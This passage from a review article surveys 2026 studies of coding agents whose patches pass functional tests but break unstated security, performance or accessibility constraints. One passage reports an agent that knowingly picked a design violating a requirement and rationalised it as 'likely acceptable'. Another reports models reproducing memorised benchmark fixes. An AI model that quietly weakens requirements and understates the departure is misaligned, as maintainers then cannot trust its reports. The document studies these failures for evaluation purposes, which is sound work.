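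One of the issues, from Django, concerns duplicate results from a database. An early human patch added a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The patch passed the tests and the maintainers accepted it, but they later reverted it because `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one other than `distinct()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()`, and its patch passed every benchmark test.

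On the SWE-bench Verified issues, 77% of that agent's patches passed the functional tests, but only 35% both passed and satisfied every constraint that applied. Another 42% passed but either violated a constraint or had none that applied. The published totals imply that between 28% and 47% of its passing patches broke at least one constraint. This range is consistent with the rate for stronger models in SWE-Gate when the constraint was withheld, and it comes from bugs that nobody planted.

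Passing the functional tests was also almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), did not exceed 0.12 for any agent. This fits the prediction that functional tests do little to prevent violations in other domains.

The exact violation rates are not very reliable because models judged the patches, and human experts agreed with the models' verdict in 80.8% of a sample of 318. Yu and colleagues also noticed that some human-written patches that maintainers had accepted break the constraints. Neither they nor He and colleagues measured how often human programmers would fail the same tasks, so these experiments can't show that agents do worse than humans.

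### Rules that agents keep while the program breaks

In the studies so far, agents complete the visible task but break the constraint. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Constraint decay*, where agents built the server side of a website from an empty folder. The required behaviour was always the same 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags, which a fixed suite checked with 291 assertions.

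The tasks varied in their structural rules. Every task named one of eight web frameworks. The baseline had no other rule, and further levels required one, two or all three of a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects). There were 80 tasks, each run three times. Three of the larger models attempted only a representative 16 tasks because of the cost.

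When all three rules applied, the average pass rate fell by 30 percentage points among the eight combinations of agent and model that had passed more than half of the assertions at baseline. The most resilient combination fell from 95.6% to 78.6%, and the least resilient from 73.0% to 27.6%. Even the most resilient combination met every requirement in only 8.3% of runs with all three rules.

Checkers inspected the code for each structural rule, and a violation reduced the run's score to zero. This penalty had little effect, because at most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests under structural rules broke one. The agents used the required database but wrote queries that returned wrong results, or they misused the mapper and crashed the program. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring the layered architecture by 9.1. Adding a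 mapper to a task that already required a database lowered scores very little.

Part of this decline probably comes from the program being harder to write, rather than from agents failing to follow rules, since an agent without a database requirement can choose simpler storage. The checkers were also lenient: a program could pass the mapper check by importing the library and never using it. Still, the contrast with SWE-Gate makes sense, because an instruction to use PostgreSQL shapes the whole program and is hard to forget, whereas a repair can work even if its error message omits one required word.

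Dente and colleagues also created 20 tasks by removing features from five existing projects. Agents had to restore the features, which meant working out each project's conventions from its code. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded more than half the time, reaching 55% in its better configuration. The tasks had no version without the conventions, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the conventions.

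### Longer lists of requirements

Real requests often include several constraints. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, collected developers' instructions and feedback to coding agents and sorted the requirements into 78 types. A language model then wrote new, specific constraints of these types for 358 repair tasks in eight groups of programming languages. For one task, an agent might have to edit files in one folder only, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a regression test before reporting completion.

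The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline agent program, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints and the whole checklist in 19.0% of tasks. The constraints barely affected its repair success rate, which was 43.6% with them and 45.3% without. Across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, the success rate rose by an average of 0.7 points when the constraints were added. This differs from the decline that Dente and colleagues found, perhaps because many of these constraints concern how the agent works and what it reports. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can also ignore the constraints without harming the repair.

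The tasks have about eight individual constraints each. If an agent satisfied each one independently 70.1% of the time, it would satisfy all eight in about 6% of tasks. The actual rate is three times higher, even though the full checklist also includes items on order and priority. Violations therefore seem to cluster in some tasks, as the theory suggested they might, although differences in checklist length explain some of the gap. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which tested models without agent tools, found that compliance with a whole list fell as the product of the individual rates. Most of those models could meet only one or two constraints together with 90% reliability.

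The 19.0% figure may also understate what agents can do. Five engineers audited the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 94% of the constraints feasible. If the other 6% were spread at random across tasks, about two tasks in five would contain at least one constraint that the agent could not meet, or could meet only by abandoning the repair. A language model judged many of the items. It agreed with human engineers 89.4% of the time overall, but less often on whether steps happened in the right order. The category for security and dangerous operations has only 49 constraints, too few for firm conclusions.

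### Not knowing a constraint and failing to satisfy it

An agent that breaks a constraint may not have known about it, or may have known and failed anyway. SWE-Gate's two conditions allow a rough estimate of how often each happens for GPT-5.5, which produced nearly the same number of working patches in both. Stating the constraint lowered its hidden-failure rate from 45.4% to 29.5%, so about two thirds of the violations remained even when the agent was told the requirement.

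Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their first patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Revising a finished patch may be harder than planning for a constraint from the start. Errors by the judges could also hide some of the improvement, because better information will not help an agent fix a violation that a judge marked by mistake.

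Agents don't always take a constraint into account, even when it is in their instructions. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label 20,726 failures in ANCHOR, where every constraint was in the request. The most common label, given to 38.2% of failures, was that the agent had not noticed the constraint. The model labelled another 21.9% as cases where the agent had given the constraint a low priority, and only 5.2% as cases where it seemed to lack the ability to comply. These causes are hypotheses about the agent's behaviour, because the model inferred them from the constraint and the judge's reasoning. The low figure for ability may also be specific to ANCHOR, since Dente and colleagues' agents clearly tried to use the required databases but failed to use them correctly.

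An agent sometimes notices a requirement, considers a design that meets it, and then chooses one that may not. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from a task in cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. When some fields fail to convert, a method must repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. It then switched to merging everything, which could overwrite good fields, and called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its code failed 2 of 69 tests.

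Wang and Zhang sort the agents' justifications into four types: the requirement can be read another way, the difficult case will not arise, a weaker version is good enough, or another requirement conflicts with it. Asking GPT-5.6-Luna to check its plan for mistakes barely raised the pass rate, from 43.4% for the unmodified agent to 44.2%. The rate reached 49.6% when the researchers asked the agent to advise the maintainers on where their description might need to change, and then to check each suggestion against the original description. This let the agent report a departure from the requirements without first regarding it as an error. Each figure comes from a single run. The requirements tested were functional, but the same justifications could easily excuse a missed security or compatibility rule.

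Learning more about the requirements and writing better code are also separate abilities. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents build projects from vague requests and can question a simulated user. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall.

When an agent doesn't know about a constraint, a project can state it or help the agent find it, as the RepoNorm trials attempt. For a constraint the agent already knows, a checker could help by reporting the violation as an error. SWE-Gate's agents never saw the results of the constraint tests, so the experiment does not show how many of the 221 violations they would have corrected if they had.

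## Controlled experiments on security

SWE-Gate has no security category, but researchers have tested agents on security more than on any other kind of unchecked requirement, partly because suitable tests already exist. When an open-source project fixes a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit), it usually publishes the fix and often adds a test that fails if the flaw returns. Researchers can hide that test from an agent and use it as a constraint test.

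### Features that people first wrote insecurely

"Vibe coding" means describing software in plain language and accepting what an agent writes with little review. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes, a benchmark for it. They started with more than 20,000 published fixes for vulnerabilities and kept those in Python projects that also changed the tests. For each fix, they went back to the version of the code just before it, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable. One AI agent deleted the feature, and a second wrote a request for it. Both worked from the vulnerable version so that the request would not give away the fix.

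Each of the 186 final tasks has functional tests from before the fix and security tests added with the fix. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. People checked every security test and rewrote any that would reject a secure solution just because it differed from the original. The average task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

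One task concerns the Django code that compares a password with its stored, scrambled form. This comparison is deliberately slow. If an account has no usable password, the secure code still runs a dummy comparison so the response takes about as long as usual. SWE-agent, an open-source agent program running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that returns immediately in this case. Login attempts are still accepted or rejected correctly, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which user names exist.

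That combination of agent and model produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate among the 12 combinations that Zhao and colleagues tested, but its joint success was only 11.8%. Of its 106 working solutions, 22 were also secure and the other 84 (79%) were hidden failures. Joint success across all 12 combinations ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. These failures occurred even though the agents' instructions included a short general reminder to consider security.

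The models that did better on functional tests did not write more secure code. On the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest on functional tests, wrote secure code most often (30.4% of cases), and Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest, did so least often (18.3%).

The tasks involve adding features rather than making repairs, and each is based on a feature that a person first wrote insecurely. People therefore failed every task by construction, so the 79% can't show that agents are worse than people. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that a fair comparison requires recreating the situations in which people introduced the flaws, and they built 105 tasks in C and C++ to do this.

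### Scores in November 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs newer commercial agents on an extended version of SusVibes, using a procedure described in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). Each agent attempts each task once, with instructions to follow security best practices but no hint that the code once had a vulnerability. The company excludes tasks whose security tests require details an agent could hardly guess. Judging by the published rates, 179 of the 200 tasks count towards the score.

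The latest results come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published on 16 November. In this benchmark, FuncPass means functional success and SecPass means joint success. The table's results from February to April come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column follows from the other two rates.

| Agent program and model | Date (2026) | Functional success | Joint success | Hidden failures among working solutions |
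| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 85.9% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 71.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43.1% |

Newer agents write secure code more often, but they also complete more tasks, which partly cancels the benefit for someone who accepts any working solution. With Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% of all tasks ended in a working but insecure solution. With Fable 5.1, 50.3% did, even though the share of tasks that ended in a working and secure solution was almost five times as high.

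Functional scores are a poor guide to security here too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same functional score in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, but GPT-5.5's joint success rate was more than twice as high. The agent program also affects joint success. According to Endor Labs, Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code.

The fixes are public, so a model may have memorised them. Endor Labs looks for signs of this, such as a long comment from the original fix that appears word for word in the agent's code, and removes confirmed cases from the score. It removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, 17 of Fable 5.1's and none of GPT-6 Astra's. These removals probably explain much of the drop in functional success from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. They also make the 43.1% in Fable 5.2's row hard to interpret, because the tasks whose fixes a model remembers may be easier or harder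 to secure than the rest.

Differences of a few points between agents mean little, since Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had a joint success rate of 7.8% in an earlier Endor Labs report and 11.2% on the later leaderboard. Another set of tests supports the overall pattern. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov tested four models from this year on 200 tasks from two other benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test for. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study.

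*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. When a program assigned an array to itself, the compiler stored the array's new length before it copied the data, so the program could pass checks that should have stopped it from reading past the end of the array. The fix swaps two lines, and every functional test in the project still passes if a programmer swaps them back. Fable 5.1 solved this task, but a project that relied only on functional tests could not have told the model's solution from the vulnerable code.

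### New weaknesses in ordinary bug fixes

SusVibes consists entirely of tasks with a known security risk, so it cannot show how often an everyday bug fix creates a vulnerability. An earlier study, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, July 2025), comes closer. It examined published patches from three agents for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench. It also used Llama 3.3, a language model without agent tools, to write patches for about 21,000 issues, including those in SWE-bench's training set.

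These issues have no security tests, so Sajadi and colleagues used three static analysis tools, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it. They counted a weakness only if it was new and at least two of the tools flagged the file it was in. By this measure, Llama introduced 185 weaknesses, and the projects' developers introduced 20 while resolving the same issues.

Among the agents, AutoCodeRover's patches introduced new weaknesses in three files, Honeycomb's in two and OpenHands' in 195. OpenHands had the most freedom to run commands and create files. Of its 195 files, 47 were tests or scripts for reproducing the bug, which would not normally become part of the product. The other 148 came from 15 issues, three of which accounted for 124 files. One patch ran to more than 500,000 lines.

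This clustering is strong, as the theory suggested it might be. Patch size was also a useful warning sign. OpenHands' vulnerable patches changed 158 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches. The difference was small for Llama, whose vulnerable patches changed 1.7 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches.

One smaller patch is an example of a cross-domain failure. Django was producing invalid database queries when a rule about unique values included a sort order. The developers' fix removed the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer and assembled the query as text, inserting database field names directly. Sajadi and colleagues write that this can address the original bug, but it also gives up Django's usual protection against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a query. An attacker would still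 need a way to influence the field names, which programmers usually write themselves.

New weaknesses appeared in about 0.7% of OpenHands' attempts and 0.1% of the other two agents' attempts. These rates are far below the 79% in SusVibes, mainly because most SWE-bench issues don't involve security-sensitive code. The tools also miss many flaws. A pattern search would be unlikely to find the missing dummy comparison in Django or the misordered lines in Vyper. These aren't hidden-failure rates, because they include patches that didn't resolve the issue, which were over 70% of each agent's patches. The models are also old, and two of the agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Package versions with known vulnerabilities are a separate risk that can be measured from pull-request records.

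### Security repairs that fail silently

In the experiments described so far, agents had an ordinary programming task and security was the unchecked constraint. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents tasks whose purpose was security. Agents had to either write a secure version of insecure code or repair a named, published vulnerability in a real project. The researchers ran seven agent programs on 150 tasks, which gave 1,030 valid runs.

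They checked each patch at four levels:

- Level 0 confirms that the code has valid syntax.
- Level 1 runs the available functional checks.
- Level 2 applies Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, and fails a patch with any finding of high severity.
- Level 3 estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the patch. It adds points for input from outside and for dangerous operations, gives the operations more weight when both are present, and subtracts points for safe practices. A score of 15 or more fails the patch.

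A patch that passed the first two levels but failed either of the others was a candidate silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates, and Bai and colleagues sorted those 170 into three categories.

| Category | Cases | What the agent did | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | Left out a necessary protection | Added a length check and renamed variables, but kept the call that let users run commands |
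| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | Added a vulnerability that the original code did not have | Wrote a secret signing key into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | Added a protection that an attacker can get around | Restricted file access by comparing text instead of resolving the actual path |

Only introduction, in which the patch breaks a requirement that the original code met, is a cross-domain failure in the strict sense. In the other two categories, the agent did not fully remove a vulnerability it was supposed to remove, so the patch is an incomplete fix. Citing all 170 cases as evidence of damage from successful fixes would therefore overstate the number more than threefold.

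The introduced flaws were also less serious on average. Bai and colleagues rated 46 of the 52 as medium severity and none as critical, whereas they rated 17 omissions as critical. Inadequate protections had the highest average exploitability score. They may also mislead a reviewer who sees that a protection exists and does not test it.

Most of the 52 introduced flaws were in places that had little to do with the repair, including 32 in configuration. Programs that divide the work among several agents accounted for 41 of the flaws, a rate of about 7% of their runs, compared with about 2% for single-agent programs. Two of the multi-agent programs, ChatDev and MetaGPT, generate configuration templates and other supporting files along with the repair, so there are more files in which a mistake can occur.

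The 170 cases amount to 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't a reliable failure rate. Reviewers examined only the patches that the automatic checks had flagged, and the researchers chose some tasks that they expected to reveal particular kinds of failure. Every run also used GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was by far the weakest in SWE-Gate. The categories probably still apply to newer agents, though perhaps in different proportions.

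### Closing every route at once

A security repair can also break something that legitimate users need, or close one route for an attacker and leave another open. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a repair as successful only if it avoids both problems.

Their 353 tasks are synthetic. For each one, a group of AI agents researched a type of weakness, designed a small application, planted vulnerabilities in it, and wrote hidden tests that try to exploit them. An automatic check then confirmed that the vulnerable application passed its functional tests and that a reference repair earned the full 100 points from the hidden grader. The median task has about 1,000 lines of code in 28 files and six distinct attack paths. The agent under test receives the code and a description of the application but has to find the vulnerabilities itself.

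Luo and colleagues tested nine models in two agent programs. The best combination, GLM-5.3 in Terminus-2, fully repaired 28.33% of the applications, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 26.06%. Partial repairs were much more common. The vulnerable applications started with an average of 44.5 points, and the agents raised the average to between 50.9 and 76.4. Kimi K3 had the highest average score but not the highest rate of complete repairs.

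Part of the explanation is that there are many paths to close. An agent with an independent 81% chance of closing each of six paths would close all six only 28% of the time. However, open paths and broken behaviour both lower the pass rate, so it does not show which was more common.

Luo and colleagues also partly matched the tasks to the agents' abilities. They model the chance that an agent of ability θ completes a task of difficulty β as σ(α(θ − β)), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and α measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. A task is most informative when the chance of success is near one half. After an initial batch of 150 tasks, the system identified the ability levels where it had too little information and generated tasks of that difficulty. This reached the target precision with 244 tasks, compared with 346 without feedback. Because of this matching,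 the 28% partly reflects how hard the researchers made the tasks, and the rate for real vulnerabilities could be quite different.

Experts reviewed 100 patches that had passed all the tests and judged eight of them incomplete.

### Hints in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent more about the risk. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. With the first, the agent read a list of all the weakness types in SusVibes and chose the relevant ones before it wrote code. With the second, the researchers told it which weakness type the task's security tests targeted. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

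| Instruction | Working solutions (of 186) | Working and secure | Hidden failures among working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 79% |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 | 73% |

Naming the exact type of weakness produced only six more secure solutions, which could be chance because each condition was run once. Stating the constraint in SWE-Gate helped GPT-5.5 more, perhaps because the agent there read the actual requirement, which is more specific than a weakness type. An agent that knows to avoid timing leaks still has to realise that an early return creates one.

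When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it lost 13 working solutions. Some solutions that had been secure stopped working, which may be another example of the reverse failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual cases. It also named about seven types of weakness per task, when there was usually only one to find, and still missed the right one in a third or more of cases.

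Besides reminders, the existing code also affects how secure an agent's work is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) compared agents working near secure and insecure code. In 96 tasks where the agent added an application to a repository that already held others, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4% lower on average when the existing applications were insecure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent completed code critical to memory safety, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings averaged 35.4%.

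Agents copied more vulnerabilities when told to follow the existing style and fewer when told to be careful about security, but they still copied some. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. They recognised the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases.

This exposes a weakness in inferring what people want from what they have already built. An agent that treats a repository as evidence of its maintainers' norms will also pick up their mistakes. The same tendency may explain the most common failure in Bai and colleagues' study, 42 cases in which the agent kept a dangerous call that was already in the code. If agents do this routinely, fixing an old vulnerability also removes a bad example they could follow.

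### Reviewers and tests written first

Several of the programs in Bai and colleagues' study include a reviewer agent. In one task, a planning agent divided the work into reading a file and formatting the response, but left out the requirement that users must not reach files outside a certain folder. A second agent implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved the function after checking that it was complete.

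Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. This is weaker evidence against reviewer agents than it seems, because the collection includes only cases where the flaw survived into the final patch. It leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught and another agent then corrected. The result is also of little use for judging the specialist reviewer suggested by the economic model, which checks only constraints, because the reviewers in these cases tended to judge progress on the task.

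People can review the patches instead, but this is expensive because they can't tell in advance which ones are insecure. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1's entire run cost $672, or about $10 for each secure solution. Someone would have to read all 156 working solutions to find the secure ones, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour. If models become cheaper and produce more working patches, review will be a growing share of the total cost.

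Writing security tests before the code would address the problem more directly. A failing security test gives the agent the same reason to keep working as a failing functional test. In the Django task, for example, a test could have checked that the slow comparison runs even when an account has no usable password, and the agent's early return would have failed it.

Writing tests first requires someone to think of the right ones. If the agent writes them, they will probably have the same gaps as its list of likely weaknesses, which missed the right type at least a third of the time. The Vyper developers could easily write a test for the order of the two lines once they knew about the flaw, but they had no particular reason to before then. Tests written first therefore seem most useful for requirements a project already knows about, such as who may read which records. The eight incomplete repairs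 in SecProbe suggest that even tests designed around known attacks will miss some flaws.

### False alarms from static analysis

Static analysis can find a particular flaw without anyone having foreseen it, and an agent can run it after every change. Its main drawback is that it also flags harmless code. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their 252 candidates, they dismissed 82, or about a third. In some, the suspicious pattern appeared only in test code that would never run in the finished product. In others, an existing safeguard made the operation safe.

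The share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how common real flaws are. Suppose a tool detects 90% of insecure patches and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones. If half of all patches are insecure, about 95% of its warnings are correct. If only 1% are insecure, about 15% are correct. The 1% rate is closer to what Sajadi and colleagues found in ordinary bug fixes. Bai and colleagues' tasks all concerned security, so a team that runs the same checks on everyday patches should expect more than a third of its warnings to be false.

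The choice of tool can reverse a comparison. In Sajadi and colleagues' study, Bandit gave 1,348 warnings about the developers' patches and 1,055 about Llama's, so the developers did worse by that measure. Semgrep, another of the three tools, gave 9 warnings about the developers' patches and 323 about Llama's. Counting only the problems that two tools flagged removed nearly all the warnings about the developers' code, but it also discards any real flaw that only one tool can detect.

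A false alarm can lead an agent to break working code, because the agent may treat the warning as an error to remove. The Debian maintainer did this with Valgrind's warnings. An agent that must clear every warning before it can finish has a similar incentive to delete important code. A safer rule would let the agent leave a warning in place if it explains why the code is safe, and have a person check the explanation.

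## Controlled experiments on performance and accessibility

Slow code usually returns the right answers, and functional tests rarely check how long it takes. An interface can work with a mouse but be useless with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. A patch can therefore pass every functional test and still fail people who have more data than the tests used, or who use a computer differently.

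### One query per row

Suppose an online shop's order report shows out-of-date customer names. An agent fixes this by making the report look up the current name for each order it prints. The test data contain three orders, so the program makes one database query for the list and three for the names. The names are correct and the test passes.

The shop has 50,000 orders, so the live report makes 50,001 queries. At one millisecond each, they take 50 seconds, compared with 4 milliseconds in the test. A server that abandons requests after 30 seconds would never deliver the report. Fetching the orders and names together would take one query in both the test and the live shop.

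A test can catch this without 50,000 orders. It could run the report with three orders and then six, and fail if the number of queries rises from four to seven. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes in real projects, counts a test that expects one call instead of many as a performance test.

The patch causes a regression if the old report was fast. If an agent wrote a new report with the same flaw, the code would be poor, but it wouldn't be a regression because there would be no earlier version. Most experiments on performance and accessibility measure new code or compare one patch with another, so they are better evidence of the quality of the code agents write than of how often a fix makes working software worse.

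### Agents' patches timed against human ones

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, timed correct patches from four models against the developers' own. They started with 1,000 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark with newer issues. For each task, they timed the test that shows whether the fault is gone, keeping the 339 tasks in which they could run that test repeatedly and time it reliably. For 262 of these, they had at least two different correct patches, counting the developer's.

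The patches differed measurably in the number of processor instructions in 42.0% of the 262 tasks, and in running time in 34.7%. Most differences were tiny. In the median task, the standard deviation among patches was 0.21% of the mean for instructions and 0.59% for time, although the largest standard deviation was over 130% of the mean.

On average, agents' patches were about as fast as the developers'. Their running time ranged from 97.5% of the developers' for GPT 5.6 to 101.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude Opus 5 resolved the most issues (87.3%) but wrote the fastest patch in only 15.0% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which resolved the fewest (81.4%), did so in 26.3%.

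In one task, the most expensive of three repair strategies cost more than twice as much as the cheapest. The two expensive ones brought back a heavy dependency (an outside package the code relies on) that the developer had deliberately removed, but every functional test passed.

The study probably misses the worst slowdowns because functional tests do so little work. Peng and colleagues had to repeat the median test about 16,000 times to fill 4 to 8 seconds, so a single run of that test took at most half a millisecond. They also excluded 206 tasks whose tests read or wrote files or used a network, since these operations make timing erratic. Some of those tests set up a database first, as a test of the order report probably would.

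Newer models don't seem to write faster patches. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of Claude and DeepSeek models on 300 SWE-bench issues. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 108. On the 71 issues that both resolved, the newer model's patches typically used 0.7% more processor time and 2.0% more memory. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs of the same patch. Patches from the two DeepSeek models did not differ significantly in processor time.

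Sun and colleagues also ran two static analysis tools. CodeQL found that 50.5% of the human patches left the code with more problems than before, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. CodeScene, which rates how easy code is to maintain, marked down 19.6% of the human patches and 15.8% to 26.3% of the models'. As with the security scanners, whether people or agents did worse depended on the tool.

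### Improving code without changing its behaviour

In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve working code without changing its behaviour. The 188 tasks come from merged pull requests in Python projects and cover documentation, error handling, library use, coding style and logic patterns, such as how deeply conditions are nested. None of these aspects concerns speed. The benchmark has 92 automatic rules divided among the five aspects, and the score is the change in the percentage of rules that the code satisfies. An output receives a score only if it first passes checks that the original behaviour is unchanged.

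Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest pass rate on those checks, at 70.0% of valid outputs. The other 30% changed something they should have preserved. Pass rates depended heavily on the agent program. Three models passed 59.1% to 67.0% of the time in Aider, but only 4.8% to 11.5% in mini-SWE-agent.

Among outputs that passed, the agents improved logic patterns by 0 to 1.3 points, less than the human developers' 1.5. Some agents did better than the developers on other aspects. The comparison favors the developers, however, because Xue and colleagues kept only human changes that raised the score. Of the roughly 227,000 file changes they collected, 6,775 raised it and 7,566 lowered it.

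Agents also break behaviour when asked to make code faster. *PerfAgent* (2026) attributes some of these failures to the agents' improvised tests, which cover too little. Its remedy is to run the project's existing tests after each round of changes, but only those that exercise the changed code. This skipped 47% to 99% of the tests, depending on the project, and more of the final patches were correct.

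### Five measures for whole applications

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, had 16 models write complete applications from short descriptions, in one pass and without agent tools. The 38 tasks came from real projects. They ran functional tests and also scored the applications on maintainability, security, robustness (how the program handles invalid input), efficiency, and use of memory and processor, mostly by comparing them with the original projects.

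No model scored above 45% on the functional tests. The average efficiency score was 34.5% for the 11 models without extended reasoning. This score is the original program's running time divided by the new program's, capped at 1, and it is zero if any efficiency test fails. A low average can therefore come from programs that crash, not just slow ones. Programs that don't work can still score well on security, because that score depends on how few serious warnings a scanner gives. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, scored 97.4% on security and 29.8% on function, perhaps because a program that does little triggers few warnings.

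In the part of the study that resembles a fix, GPT-5.2 received the results of generated tests and made one round of repairs. Its functional score fell from 41.8% to 37.7%, security from 92.1% to 78.9%, and efficiency from 42.8% to 15.0%. The repairs may have damaged several domains at once, but this result comes from a single model, and newly failing efficiency tests could explain most of the drop in efficiency.

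### When a slowdown counts as a regression

Running time varies even when the code stays the same. When Pan and colleagues repeated their measurements, the standard deviation of the running time was typically 2.2% of the mean, and about 5.6% for the noisiest projects. Suppose a team rejects any patch that appears at least 5% slower than the old code. If the noise is random and follows a normal distribution, patches that change nothing would be rejected at these rates:

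| Measurement | Typical project (2.2% noise) | Noisy project (5.6% noise) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run of each version | 6% | 26% |
| Average of five runs of each version | 0.02% | 8% |

Peng and colleagues reduced the noise by reserving processor cores for each measurement and running every patch in five separate processes. They also counted instructions. Other work on the machine affects this count much less than it affects running time. They then used Welch's analysis of variance to compare the differences between patches with the variation between runs of the same patch.

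This test shows whether a difference is real, but a real difference can be too small to matter. In one task from xarray, a Python library for labelled data, the patches' instruction counts differed by only 0.075%, yet the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). A team therefore needs to set a minimum difference as well as run a significance test. The right minimum depends on the code, since a 5% slowdown hardly matters in a monthly report but could be serious in a function that runs on every request. The workload matters more than the minimum or the test, because with only three orders the slow report loses just a few milliseconds.

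### What accessibility checkers can detect

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main standard for accessible websites. They require that people can perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and that the page works with current and future technology (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025, *AccessGuru*). Each of these four principles has testable success criteria at three levels, from A (the minimum) to AAA.

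Some criteria are numerical, such as a contrast ratio between text and its background of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text. Others require judgement, such as the requirement that every meaningful image have alternative text that a screen reader can read aloud and that conveys what the image shows.

Fathallah and colleagues divide violations into three kinds:

- Syntactic violations are missing or malformed code, such as an image with no alternative text.
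- Layout violations are visual or structural barriers, such as poor contrast.
- Semantic violations are labels or descriptions that exist but don't help, such as the alternative text "image" on a photograph of a woman in a pharmacy.

Rule-based checkers such as axe-core find many syntactic and layout violations. They can check whether an image has alternative text, but not whether the text describes the image. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automatic checkers can reliably test 30% to 50% of WCAG criteria.

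Websites made by people often have accessibility faults too. A 2025 WebAIM survey, cited by Fathallah and colleagues, found that 94.8% of a million heavily visited pages failed the accessibility guidelines. An agent trained on existing websites has therefore learned from many pages with these faults.

### Ninety websites built by agents

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had agents build 90 websites, each a version of a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal. The requests described the features but did not explicitly ask for accessibility. An automated browser worked through each site's main tasks, and three checkers examined the pages along the way, because some violations appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form.

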